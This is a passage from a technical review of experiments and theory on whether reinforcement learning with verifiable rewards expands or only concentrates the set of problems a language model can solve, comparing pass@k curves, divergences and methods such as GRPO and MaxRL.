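Yang therefore subtracts the base's pass@k from the trained model's on each problem and averages the differences into a single curve. To estimate how much the curve could vary by chance, Yang multiplies each problem's deviation from the average by a random weight, using the same weight at every k, and repeats this 4,000 times. This produces a band designed to contain the whole true curve with 95% probability. A crossover counts as established only if the band lies entirely above zero at one k and entirely below zero at a larger one.

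Tests of nine public RLVR models, with limits of 3k to 16k tokens, found little evidence of crossovers. Only one model met the criterion, and it did so narrowly and no longer met it after a correction for the number of tests. Four of the nine came from Yue and colleagues' study, where their pass@k curves had all visibly crossed those of their base models.

These tests could easily have missed real crossovers. Yang estimates that the test of ProRL-1.5B, one of the nine models and trained from the same base as DeepScaleR, had only a 21% chance of detecting its loss at large k. That test used 1,000 problems and 256 samples per problem from each model. An 80% chance would require about 8,000 problems. Adding problems helps more than adding samples per problem. In a simulation based on DeepScaleR, about a million outputs spread over 4,000 problems gave an 88% chance of detecting a loss, while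 the same number spread over 1,000 problems gave 49%.

Yang then sampled each model 128 times per problem, with a 32k limit, on 1,060 competition problems that were not in DeepScaleR's training set.

| Model | Difference at k = 1 | Difference at k = 128 | Where the base first leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +0.076 | −0.020 | Between k = 11 and k = 61 |
| ProRL-1.5B | +0.114 | −0.021 | Between k = 12 and k = 63 |
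| AceReason-7B | +0.053 | +0.008 | No supported loss |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +0.037 | −0.001 | No supported loss |

For the two smaller models, the limit still cut off the base model more often. This put the base model at a disadvantage, so it can't explain that model's lead at large k. Crossovers therefore occur, but RLVR doesn't always produce them.

### Which problems cause the loss

DeepScaleR solved 12 problems that its base had missed in 128 samples and missed 33 that the base had solved. The difference of 21 problems out of 1,060 accounts for the whole deficit of 0.020 at k = 128. For ProRL, the figures were 11 and 33.

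Yang shows that removing the 33 lost problems eliminates the crossover. At k = 128 this has to happen, because only the gains and the unchanged problems remain. A better comparison removes the 33 hardest problems that the base model had solved, whether or not the trained model solved them, and this leaves the crossover in place. The loss therefore comes from a particular minority of problems rather than from hard problems in general.

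Training can have different effects on problems that were equally hard for the base model. The base model solved each of two AIME problems 14 times in 128 attempts, while ProRL solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all. Such differences lower average pass@k even when the average success rate stays the same. Two problems with success rates of 1% have an average pass@256 of 92%, but if one rate is 2% and the other is zero, the average is 50%.

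The wrong answers on the lost problems give some evidence about the two patterns. More than 99% of the trained models' outputs ended with an answer in the required format, and between 51% and 58% gave a single repeated wrong answer. In about half of the cases, this was also the base model's most common wrong answer, which is consistent with tempering. In the rest, training had favoured a different wrong answer. Tempering the distribution over answers can't do this because it preserves their order, though tempering the distribution over whole texts could. On nine problems that ProRL persistently failed, it succeeded in only 17% of attempts even when given the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution from the base model.

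Yang also trained several models from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and tested them on 3,000 new problems. Four GRPO versions fell behind the base at values of k between 178 and 234, and trailed by 10 to 17 problems at k = 4,096. But chance could explain all four of those deficits, and only one of the crossovers met the criterion. A version fine-tuned on reference solutions stayed ahead throughout and led by 24 problems at k = 4,096. In a separate test on 1,000 problems, GRPO reduced the average number of distinct answers per problem from 18.2 to about 4, while fine-tuning reduced it to 8.6. The GRPO runs lasted only 100 updates, so they may not show what longer training would do.

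### A theorem on the price of a pass@1 gain

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, describes conditions under which a gain in pass@1 must come with a loss elsewhere. The theorem assumes a fixed set of solution strategies shared across problems. Strategy j solves problem x with a fixed probability q_xj, and the policy chooses strategy j with probability w_j, so the success rate on problem x is

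ρ_x = Σ_j w_j q_xj

Training changes only the weights w_j. In the ideal case, it multiplies each weight by exp(τf_j) and rescales the results to sum to 1, where f_j is strategy j's average success rate over all problems and τ measures the amount of training.

The two-problem example fits this description. Suppose strategy 1 solves problem 1 in 90% of attempts and never solves problem 2, while strategy 2 solves problem 2 in 3% of attempts and never solves problem 1. A base model that uses strategy 1 a third of the time and strategy 2 otherwise has success rates of 0.3 on problem 1 and 0.02 on problem 2. Strategy 1 has the higher average success rate, so training shifts the policy towards using it every time, and the success rates approach 0.9 and 0.

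The theorem's first assumption is that each strategy is the only one that can solve some group of problems. The weights add to 1, so raising one strategy's weight lowers another's, and the model then solves the problems that depend on that other strategy less often. Every gain in pass@1 therefore lowers the success rate on some problem. It isn't enough for each strategy to be the best on some problem, because a generalist strategy that is nearly as good can replace several specialists without any loss. Liu also proves a version in which other strategies may occasionally solve a specialist's problems.

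A loss on one problem doesn't guarantee a crossover without a second assumption, namely that every strategy able to solve the base's hardest problems has an average success rate below the base's pass@1. Training then makes all of these strategies less common, so the lowest per-problem success rate falls and the base must lead once k is large enough. If a generally successful strategy can also solve the hardest problems, the loss may fall on easier ones and the curves need not cross.

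Liu also calculates how much smaller the gain in pass@1 is when a policy's losses are limited. In the example, if no success rate may fall below half its base value, the best policy has success rates of 0.6 and 0.01. Its gain in pass@1 is 0.145 instead of 0.29, but its pass@64 is 0.74 instead of 0.50. If no success rate may fall at all, there is no gain in pass@1.

These losses depend on the problems sharing strategies. Liu shows that if each problem had its own policy and training followed the exact gradient, no success rate would fall. On this account, a crossover is a side effect of what the model learned on other problems, although noise from small groups of samples can also cause temporary losses.

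The paper's broadest claim is that reinforcement learning can't widen the range of problems a model solves. This depends on the assumption that training only changes how often the model uses fixed strategies. If training also makes a strategy work better, q_xj rises and a gain doesn't have to cause a loss. The theorem also doesn't support sharpening any more than relocation. The factor exp(τf_j) depends on how well a strategy works, not on how often the base model used it, so a strategy that the base model used once in a million samples could become the most common.

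The empirical support is limited because Liu trained no language models and relied on simulations and published curves. The main text reports no crossovers in 400 simulations where the second assumption fails, but the appendix reports them in 15%. The appendix also assumes that every strategy has some chance of solving every problem, which contradicts the first assumption in its strict form. In one published comparison, a GRPO-trained model scored 0.149 higher than its base at k = 1 and 0.008 lower at k = 256, but the data are too coarse to rule out chance. Yang found lost problems even for AceReason-7B, whose pass@k curve did not cross its base's. This fits the claim that gains come with losses, but it doesn't show that real models have the specialized strategies the theorem requires.

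## Experiments in which training concentrated the base model's outputs

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that RLVR mainly makes a base model's existing solutions more frequent. It compares trained models with their starting models on mathematics, code and visual reasoning, using 128 to 1,024 samples per problem in mathematics. In mathematics, the starting models were pretrained versions of Qwen2.5 (7 to 32 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). For code and visual reasoning, the starting models had already been fine-tuned.

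In all three areas, the trained models led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Later tests had limited statistical power and could confirm few crossovers of this kind.

Yue and colleagues also followed a single GRPO run. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level questions, and tested it on those problems and on 821 new ones. The table gives scores in percent.

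| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On the new problems, pass@1 rose 15 points in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 fell by less than one point. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose another 3 points and pass@256 fell by more than 4. A comparison of six training algorithms used GRPO's scores from step 150. Three of the six slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on the new problems, and all six did on MATH500.

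After training, models failed to solve some problems they had solved before. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Of about 50 problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, only the starting model solved four and only the trained model solved one. Chance could explain some of these differences.

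To check for lucky guesses, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems each model solved. They found at least one sound solution for five of the base model's six problems, excluding one ambiguous case, and for four of the trained model's six. This suggests that most of the base model's successes weren't guesses, although the sample is tiny.

### How likely the base finds the trained model's outputs

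Yue and colleagues also measured per-token cross-entropy. For each of two AIME problems, they sampled 16 responses from the base model and 16 from the trained model, then computed the perplexity of every response under the base model. The trained model's responses had perplexities in the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses. Their average surprisal per token was therefore lower than is typical of the base model's responses, which agrees with Karan and Du's likelihood histogram.

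This is direct evidence of a negative surprisal shift per token, but only for two problems. Like that histogram, it leaves out the trained policy's entropy, so it can't separate sharpening from the remainder. Yue and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that all of the trained model's reasoning paths already exist in the base model's distribution. A low average surprisal per token can't establish this, because it can hide rare but decisive choices.

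In another test, on AMC23, they raised the trained model's sampling temperature from 0.6 to 0.9, which increased its token entropy from 0.22 to 0.47, close to the base model's. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. If training had only lowered the token temperature, raising it again should have roughly restored the base model's pass@k curve. The test doesn't rule out sharpening of the distribution over whole texts, which a change in token temperature can't reverse.

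A KL penalty didn't prevent the loss either. With a coefficient of 0.001, pass@1 was about the same as without the penalty, but pass@128 was much lower. Training with 32 samples per question instead of 8 helped a little, but the base model still overtook the trained model.

Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate text written by a stronger "teacher" model, gave a different result. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the distilled version had higher pass@k throughout the measured range. A teacher can supply solutions that the student would hardly ever have sampled, but the experiment didn't test how unlikely the distilled model's solutions were under the base model.

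Most of these models were small compared with commercial reasoning models. In slides for the NeurIPS conference, Yue and colleagues added a test of Mistral's Magistral Medium, a larger model that they describe as trained purely with RLVR and near the frontier at the time. They concluded that the pattern held there too, but they call the experiment preliminary, and one model is weak evidence about the effect of scale.

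### Solutions preserved, lost and gained

Wu and colleagues counted the changes on a larger scale. They define a correct answer as preserved if both models give it with a probability above some threshold ε, lost if only the base does, and gained if only the trained model does. They tested this by checking whether at least one of a fixed number of samples was correct, so each figure below is a number of problems. They drew 4,096 or 8,192 samples per problem for mathematics and 1,024 or 2,048 for most other tasks. They tested OLMo-2-1B only on mathematics, with 256 samples. All the starting models had already been fine-tuned.

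| Trained model | Preserved | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| AceReason-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Losses exceed gains in every row, but not always by enough to rule out chance. If each problem solved by only one model were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least as uneven as OLMo's 83 gains to 104 losses would occur about one time in seven, and one at least as uneven as Phi-4's would occur even more often. A split as uneven as ProRL's 48 gains to 175 losses would almost never occur.

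These counts don't measure how much probability moved. A problem counts as lost even if the base model solved it only once in 8,192 attempts, and as gained whether the trained model solves it once or every time. Wu and colleagues attribute the gains partly to training that combined fragments the base model could already write, and partly to better formatting, which let the verifier accept answers it had rejected before.

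They also compared RLVR with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate supplied solutions. Both runs started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and used the same problems. Across six benchmarks, with 256 samples per problem, the fine-tuned model solved 101 problems that the base model did not, and failed 50 that the base model solved. The model trained with DAPO, an RLVR method, gained 48 and lost 112. This is good evidence that the training objective matters, although fine-tuning had an advantage because the supplied solutions contained information the base model might not have produced itself.

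In another run, the model lost more problems as training continued. After 30 steps of DAPO training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had lost 22 problems and gained 13 on the OlympiadBench mathematics benchmark. After 300 steps, it had lost 61 and gained 5.

Wu and colleagues measured entropy in five pairs of models. Answer entropy, which measures the variety of final answers, fell in all five pairs, but token entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty at each step, rose in two and fell in three. For ProRL-1.5B, answer entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66 nats while average token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52. Its average response also shortened from 10,400 tokens to about 6,500. Multiplying length by token entropy suggests that the entropy of its whole texts fell by roughly a quarter. Skywork-OR1-7B had lower token entropy than AceReason-7B but slightly higher answer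 entropy, so token entropy doesn't reliably rank models by the variety of their answers.

Their perplexity test measured something different from Yue and colleagues'. They calculated the perplexity of solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4 under both the base and ProRL. For AIME 2024 problems that neither the base nor ProRL solved, the perplexity of Claude's solutions rose from 8.8 under the base to 14.9 under ProRL. Training had therefore made these solutions less likely, but text from a third model can't be used to measure the divergence between the base and ProRL.

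### A small share of changed tokens

A large change in success rate could come from small changes to the next-token distribution at every position or from large changes at a few. To test this, a team at Alibaba took texts written by two RLVR models based on Qwen2.5-32B and compared the trained model's next-token distribution with the base model's at every position (*Sparse but Critical*, 2026). They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of two distributions from their midpoint and can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

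On the 2024 AIME, the divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for the DAPO model and more than 98% for SimpleRL, a model trained with GRPO. Supervised fine-tuning changed a much larger share of positions. Even a small share can be many tokens in a long response. Wu and colleagues found that the DAPO model's AIME responses averaged about 6,900 tokens, and 17% of that is nearly 1,200.

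This method shows where the change occurs but doesn't divide it into surprisal and entropy. It also understates the largest changes, because each position can contribute at most 0.69 nats to the Jensen–Shannon total. If a token's probability rises from 0.001 to 1, that position contributes 6.9 nats to KL(π || π0), ten times that maximum.

To test whether the changed positions matter, the team had one model generate text and replaced its token with one sampled from the other model wherever the two diverged by more than a set threshold. The table gives results for the 2024 AIME and counts only the replacements that changed the token.

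| Model writing the text | Source of replacements | Average number replaced | Share of tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 | 3.9% | From 8% to above 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 | 5% | From 26% to about 8% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 | 7.8% | From 8% to above 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 | 10.1% | From 45% to about 8% |

A small share of choices was therefore enough to produce or remove almost all of the gain. The method uses the trained model at every position to decide where to intervene, so this result doesn't mean that the base model could have identified those choices by itself.

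The replacements were usually among the base model's leading candidates. At positions with a divergence above 0.1, the trained model's top-ranked token was also the base's top-ranked token about 30% of the time. It was in the base's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. A high-ranked token can still be improbable, since the third-ranked token may have a probability of 1% if the first has 95%. The team also says that the less common cases in which training promoted improbable tokens may still be important.

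### When plausible tokens make an improbable text

Even if every changed token was plausible under the base model, the whole text may not have been. Twenty tokens with a base probability of 0.2 each have a joint probability of 0.2²⁰, or about 1 in 10¹⁴, a surprisal of 32.2 nats. At first sight this looks like extreme relocation, even though the base model would sample each token one time in five.

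The joint probability alone isn't enough to decide, because the base model's own choices at those 20 positions may be just as improbable. Suppose that at each position the trained policy always chooses a particular token to which the base model gives probability 0.2, and everything else stays the same. The result depends on how the base model divides the remaining 0.8. The last three columns are in nats.

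| Base probabilities at each position | Average surprisal of the base's own 20 choices | Surprisal of the policy's 20 choices | Surprisal shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five tokens at 0.2 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 20.6 | 32.2 | 11.6 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 10.0 | 32.2 | 22.2 |

The KL divergence is 32.2 nats in all three cases. In the first, every sequence of choices is equally likely under the base model, so the policy's sequence is no more surprising than any other and the whole divergence is an entropy drop. In the third, the policy makes the base model's less likely choice 20 times in a row, and more than two-thirds of the divergence is surprisal shift. The team's rankings can't distinguish the first case from the third, since a token with probability 0.2 could rank second in either.

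Whether the base model can reach a correct answer within a sampling budget also depends on how many sequences lead to one. Suppose there is one good token at each of 20 positions, and the base model gives each a probability of 0.2. If a correct answer requires all 20, the base model will in practice never succeed. If any eight are enough, it succeeds 3% of the time. In the second case, raising each good token's probability to 0.5 increases the success rate to 87%, with a divergence of only 4.5 nats.

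The large-k results suggest that many AIME problems resemble the more forgiving case. The base model couldn't have solved 23 of 30 problems within about 1,000 samples if each required one exact sequence of 20 such choices. It may still be very unlikely to produce the trained model's particular texts, even on problems that it sometimes solves by another route. To check, researchers would need to add up the base model's surprisal at the trained model's choices in the changed positions and compare the total with the base model's entropy at those positions.

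### Finishing, reliability and reach

Part of a gain in pass@1 may come from models answering before the token limit, without any improvement in their reasoning. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) separates this effect exactly. It compares 20 RLVR models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters to their starting models, all of which had been trained to reason at length. Each model answered every problem eight times.

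At a given token limit, pass@1 is the share of responses that finish multiplied by the share of finished responses that are correct. Leaving aside problems that the base never solves, the change in pass@1 is the sum of

finishing = (change in the share finished) × (trained model's accuracy when finished)

reliability = (base's share finished) × (change in accuracy when finished)

Suppose the base model finishes 60% of its responses and gets 50% of those right, while the trained model finishes 90% and gets 60% of those right. Pass@1 rises from 0.30 to 0.54. The higher completion rate accounts for 0.18 of the increase, and the higher accuracy on finished responses accounts for 0.06.

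The third part, reach, concerns problems on which one model finished all eight responses and got every one wrong. Reach is the trained model's score on the problems the base failed in this way, minus the base's score on the problems the trained model failed in this way, with the difference divided by the total number of problems. The subtraction corrects for chance failures, and adding the subtracted amount back to reliability makes the three parts sum to the change in pass@1.

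Finishing accounted for 82% of the change at limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, counting gains and losses by absolute size. At the limits used in training, the average gains on 300 physics problems were 1.7 points from finishing, 2.6 from reliability and 0.3 from reach. The gain from reach did not exceed 2.1 points on any of four physics and mathematics sets.

Yang checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. After further sampling and reading, only five (3.5%) still counted as problems where the trained model had solved the physics and the base model hadn't. In a separate check, Yang used language models to identify the steps that made the trained model right where the base model was usually wrong. All 26 decisive steps they identified also appeared in other responses from the base model, which often stated the right step but failed to carry it through.

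With only eight samples, a gain can count as reach even if the base model sometimes solves the problem. A base model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 66% chance of failing all eight attempts, so raising its success rate to 90% would usually count as reach. The small figures are therefore fairly strong evidence that such changes were uncommon, or that similar losses offset them. Losses can offset gains because the measure is a net one. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, 128 cases favoured the trained models and 153 favoured the base models.

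The requirement that the base model finish all eight responses also excludes some candidate problems. If unsolved problems included those that the base model never solved but left some responses unfinished on, reach for ProRL v2 would be 6.7 points. Like pass@k, the split uses only success rates and doesn't measure the probability that the base model assigns to the trained model's responses.

The same trade-off appears outside mathematics and physics. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping* (2026) reports that on instruction-following tasks, pass@1 rose while best@32, the best result among 32 samples, fell.

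### Why frequent successes gain most

These experiments share a mechanism: training reinforces only the outputs that the current policy samples. To see the effect on one prompt, give each output y its own logit. A small step of gradient ascent on the success rate ρ changes that logit in proportion to

π(y) × (r(y) − ρ)

where r(y) is the 0/1 reward. Among correct outputs, the only difference is the factor π(y). An output that the policy gives 20% of the time gets 100 times the push of one it gives 0.2% of the time, because training samples it 100 times as often.

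Suppose these are the only two correct outputs and a single wrong output has the remaining 79.8% of the probability. If training follows this gradient until the success rate reaches 90%, the common correct output rises from 20% to 89.8%, while the rare one falls from 0.2% to 0.15%, even though the verifier accepts both. The exponential tilt would have raised the rare one to 0.89%, because it multiplies the probabilities of both correct outputs by the same factor.

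Sampling in small groups makes this worse. A group of 16 contains the rare output only about 3% of the time. When the rare output does appear, GRPO gives it the same advantage as any other correct output in the group, so the update doesn't compensate for its rarity. Penalizing wrong outputs doesn't help much either. Wu and colleagues show that when training penalizes a wrong token, the logits of the other tokens rise in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely alternative gains the most.

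Yue and colleagues add that the number of possible texts is vast and that most departures from the base model's usual outputs are nonsense. Pretraining makes reinforcement learning feasible by keeping most samples sensible, but it also keeps them close to what the base model would have produced.

Wu and colleagues try to prove that this tendency reflects a limit on training. They show that an output with zero probability under the base model stays at zero, but a softmax network gives every output some probability. For rare outputs, they bound the growth in probability by a factor of exp(2ηTK), where η is the learning rate, T the length of the text and K the number of updates. They treat the resulting probability as negligible because any fixed multiple of a small enough probability is still small. But the factor can be enormous with long texts and many updates, so the bound doesn't show that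 rare outputs must stay rare.

The mechanism favours common correct outputs only when there are some. If the output with a probability of 0.2% is the only correct one, every success reinforces it, and each update makes it more likely to be sampled. Later samples come from the updated policy, so training can build on outputs that the base model would rarely have produced.

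## Experiments in which training reached outputs the base model rarely gave

A verifier can reward a rare solution only after the policy has produced it. If the base model solves a problem 0.1% of the time, a group of 16 samples contains a correct output with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or about 1.6%. If a group contains none, its rewards are all zero and the problem adds nothing to the update. Training on the problem five times draws 80 samples, but at this success rate the chance that any of them is correct is still only about 8%.

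Training can still reach outputs the base model rarely gave by working in steps, because one network produces the outputs for every problem. Suppose a solution requires three skills, and the base model applies each one correctly 10% of the time, independently. It then solves the whole problem 0.1% of the time. On easier problems that need only one of the skills, 81% of groups contain at least one success. If training on those problems raises each skill to 50%, the success rate on the hard problem rises 125-fold, to 12.5%, without any reward on that problem. At that rate, 88% of the hard problem's groups contain a success.

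### Slow starts and abrupt gains

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, summarize earlier work by Sun and colleagues (2025), who saw outright failures on some problems and abrupt "grokking" transitions on others, where performance improved rapidly after a long period without progress. Smooth training can also produce abrupt gains, so such gains are not necessarily sudden discoveries.

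In this example, a prompt has one correct output and one wrong one, each with its own logit, and training follows the exact gradient from a success rate of 0.1% to 90%. The table shows how the training time divides under each of three objectives: the success rate ρ itself, GRPO's 2 arcsin(√ρ), and ln ρ.

| Success rate | Maximizing ρ | Maximizing 2 arcsin(√ρ) | Maximizing ln ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
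| 0.1% to 1% | 88% | 63% | 13% |
| 1% to 10% | 9% | 21% | 14% |
| 10% to 90% | 3% | 16% | 73% |

When the objective is the plain success rate, the model takes nearly nine-tenths of the run to reach one success in 100 attempts, and most of the visible improvement comes at the very end. A researcher who stopped halfway would report a failure, and one who saw only the final rise might report a new ability, although the base model would have solved the problem about once in 1,000 samples. Distinguishing a new ability from a rare existing one requires drawing many more samples from the base model than were used in training.

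If slow starts explain some failures, longer training should help. The ProRL paper argued in 2025 that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. In the independent counts by Wu and colleagues and by Yang, given earlier, ProRL models gained the ability to solve some problems but lost it on at least three times as many. Most of Wu and colleagues' tests used thousands of samples per problem, so the gains in their count are good candidates for relocation. Long training therefore seems able to add solutions, though some of these gains may come from better formatting or from chance on problems that both models solve very rarely.

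### Combining skills

The example with three skills assumed that a model can combine skills it has learned separately. The experimental evidence for this is mixed. Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has, but *Select and Improve* (2026) found that the gains depended on the fine-tuning data. Its problems chain together several calculations over a finite field (a number system with finitely many elements), and the model has to use each result in the next part. Reinforcement learning brought large gains on chains of three to five parts when the fine-tuning data included two-part chains, but no improvement when the data contained no chains, even though the model could do the individual calculations. The sampling obstacle would explain this difference if a model that has never seen a chain almost never completes one.

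*OMEGA* (2025) also found little transfer from separate skills. After reinforcement learning on two mathematical skills, models often scored above 69% on each but in almost all cases failed on problems that needed both. On problems that called for a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. Consistent with these results, *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks, although training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills.

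*Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems joined so that the second needed the answer to the first, then tested them on chains of three. Accuracy was 69.4% for a 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 40.3% after reinforcement learning on the original problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, it was 78.4% compared with 58.5%. These gains are evidence of generalization to longer chains, but they provide little evidence about rare outputs, because models trained on the original problems already answered at least 40% of the chains correctly.

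Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied the order in which a model learned to solve Countdown problems, which require combining given numbers into an expression that equals a target. They represented each expression as a tree, in which every branch is a smaller calculation, and tracked the success rate for each tree shape. The model learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, unbalanced ones, and it generalized to problems with more numbers and to shapes absent from training. Learning in steps would produce this order. However, the base model may already have produced those absent shapes often, so these results alone don't establish relocation.

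### Rewarding rare proofs

The proof assistant Lean checks every step of a formal proof, so a model can't get credit for a lucky answer, as it might on a mathematics benchmark. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) used GRPO to train DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a prover that had already been fine-tuned, on 9,600 theorems. On 200 held-out theorems, GRPO clearly improved the success rate for up to 16 attempts, but the starting model did better with several hundred attempts.

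The paper explains the pattern with a simple calculation. GRPO's clipping rule stops rewarding an increase once an output's probability has grown by about 20% in one update. Suppose the probability of every correct output grows by 20%. For a theorem with a success rate of 1 in 512, pass@512 rises from 63% to 70%. For one with a success rate of 1 in 8, pass@512 was already almost 100% and has almost no room to rise. Raising pass@N therefore depends on theorems whose success rate is near 1/N.

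He and colleagues then checked which correct proofs had become more likely. For each of the first 800 training problems, they ranked the 32 samples by their probability under the starting model and compared each correct proof's probability before and after training. Proofs near the top of the ranking usually became more likely, while the lowest-ranked ones almost never did. This result goes further than the sampling argument in the previous section, because the policy had produced these rare proofs and the verifier had accepted them. He and colleagues suspect a bias in the optimizer. Competition between outputs may also contribute, since raising the probability of common correct proofs leaves less for all other outputs.

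Their remedy, the unlikeliness reward, pays less for common correct proofs:

r = R × [1 − 0.25 × (G − rank)/G]

R is 1 for a correct proof and 0 for a wrong one, G is the group size, and a higher rank means a less likely sample. If correct, the most likely sample in a group gets a reward of about 0.75, and the least likely gets about 1. A second remedy is to take more than one gradient step on each batch. The first step can push the common proofs past the clipping limit, so later steps act mainly on the rare ones.

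| Method | Training theorems solved, out of 9,600 |
|---|---|
| Starting model, no training | 7,707 |
| GRPO | 7,860 |
| GRPO, three steps per batch | 8,006 |
| GRPO, unlikeliness reward | 8,023 |
| GRPO, unlikeliness reward and two steps per batch | 8,065 |

Each theorem appeared only once in the run, so these gains came from generalizing from earlier theorems. On the held-out set, the unlikeliness reward also improved pass@N at large N but slightly lowered it at N = 1 and 2. All the modified versions used a KL penalty five times as strong as plain GRPO's, though He and colleagues found that the stronger penalty alone brought no substantial improvement.

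A difference of 358 theorems is too large to be sampling noise. A stronger objection is that the starting model might have solved more theorems with a larger budget, because the counts in the table allow only 32 attempts per theorem. A theorem that a model proves in 2% of attempts goes unsolved in 32 attempts about half the time. He and colleagues also chose most of the theorems because an earlier search had found proofs for them. The experiment shows that training can favour rarer correct proofs over common ones, but the starting model could probably have found most of these proofs in a few hundred samples. The ranking also uses the probability of the whole text, so a proof can count as unlikely because it is long or oddly worded.

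### Giving hard problems more weight

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changes the weight of each problem instead of the reward for each output. Its method, MaxRL, aims to maximize the average of ln ρ, where ρ is the model's success rate on a problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a rise in ρ from 0.1% to 1% counts as 0.009 and a rise from 50% to 60% counts as 0.1. On the logarithmic scale, the first counts as 2.30 and the second as 0.18.

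The logarithm can be written as a series:

ln ρ = −[(1 − ρ) + (1 − ρ)²/2 + (1 − ρ)³/3 + …]

If ρ is the probability that one sample succeeds, then (1 − ρ)ᵏ is the probability that k samples all fail, so raising ln ρ means raising pass@1 + pass@2/2 + pass@3/3 + …. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes only the first term, pass@1. With N samples per problem, the practical version of MaxRL uses the first N − 1 terms, so drawing more samples adds terms to the objective as well as making the estimate less noisy.

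In code, MaxRL differs from GRPO only in dividing by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation. A single correct output among 16 then has an advantage of 15, compared with 3.87 under GRPO. With eight correct outputs, both methods give 1. MaxRL therefore learns more from a rare success, but a group with no successes still produces no update, so it can't make the first success appear any sooner. Within a single problem, it gives every correct output the same advantage, so the objective doesn't favor rare solutions over common ones.

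An image-classification test shows how much the number of samples matters. The network started with random weights and had to choose among 1,000 classes, so its initial success rate was about 0.1%. Ordinary reinforcement learning never raised it above 0.3%. MaxRL approached the accuracy of standard supervised training once it had at least 1,024 samples per image. At the initial success rate, 1,024 samples would include at least one correct answer 64% of the time.

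The paper then reports training a tiny model to solve mazes and a 360-million-parameter language model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Scores are percentages.

| Task | Method | pass@1 | pass@k at large k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | GRPO | 39.6 | 43.0 (k = 256) |
| Mazes | MaxRL | 84.4 | 94.3 (k = 256) |
| GSM8K | GRPO | 29.3 | 48.8 (k = 1,024) |
| GSM8K | MaxRL | 33.2 | 83.4 (k = 1,024) |

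On GSM8K, GRPO's pass@k fell far below the starting model's as training went on, while MaxRL's stayed above it for much of the run. Much of the gap between the two methods therefore comes from coverage that GRPO lost.

The more direct evidence of relocation comes from training Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model, with either GRPO or MaxRL for 1,000 steps on about 50,000 mathematics problems. Given 4,096 attempts at each of the 30 problems on the 2025 AIME, the base model and the GRPO version each solved 23, and the MaxRL version solved 27. Those 27 included all 23 that the base model solved, and the GRPO version also solved one of the other four. On the three problems that only the MaxRL version solved, it produced 15 correct outputs in total.

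Those 15 successes came from 12,288 attempts, a rate of about 1 in 820. The base model had none in the same number of attempts, which suggests an average rate below about 1 in 4,100, although choosing the three problems after seeing the results exaggerates the contrast. Training probably raised the success rate several times over, but it moved very little probability. Even if the base model's rate had been one in a million, the smallest divergence that could produce the new rate would be less than 0.01 nats.

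The success rate is also close to that of uniform guessing among the 1,000 possible AIME answers, which would be right about 12 times in 12,288. Neither model guesses uniformly, and the base model's zero correct answers are evidence against luck alone, but the number of correct answers isn't enough to establish that the reasoning was sound. Contamination is a weaker objection, because the base model should also have benefited if the problems had leaked into pretraining, and GRPO used the same training problems as MaxRL.

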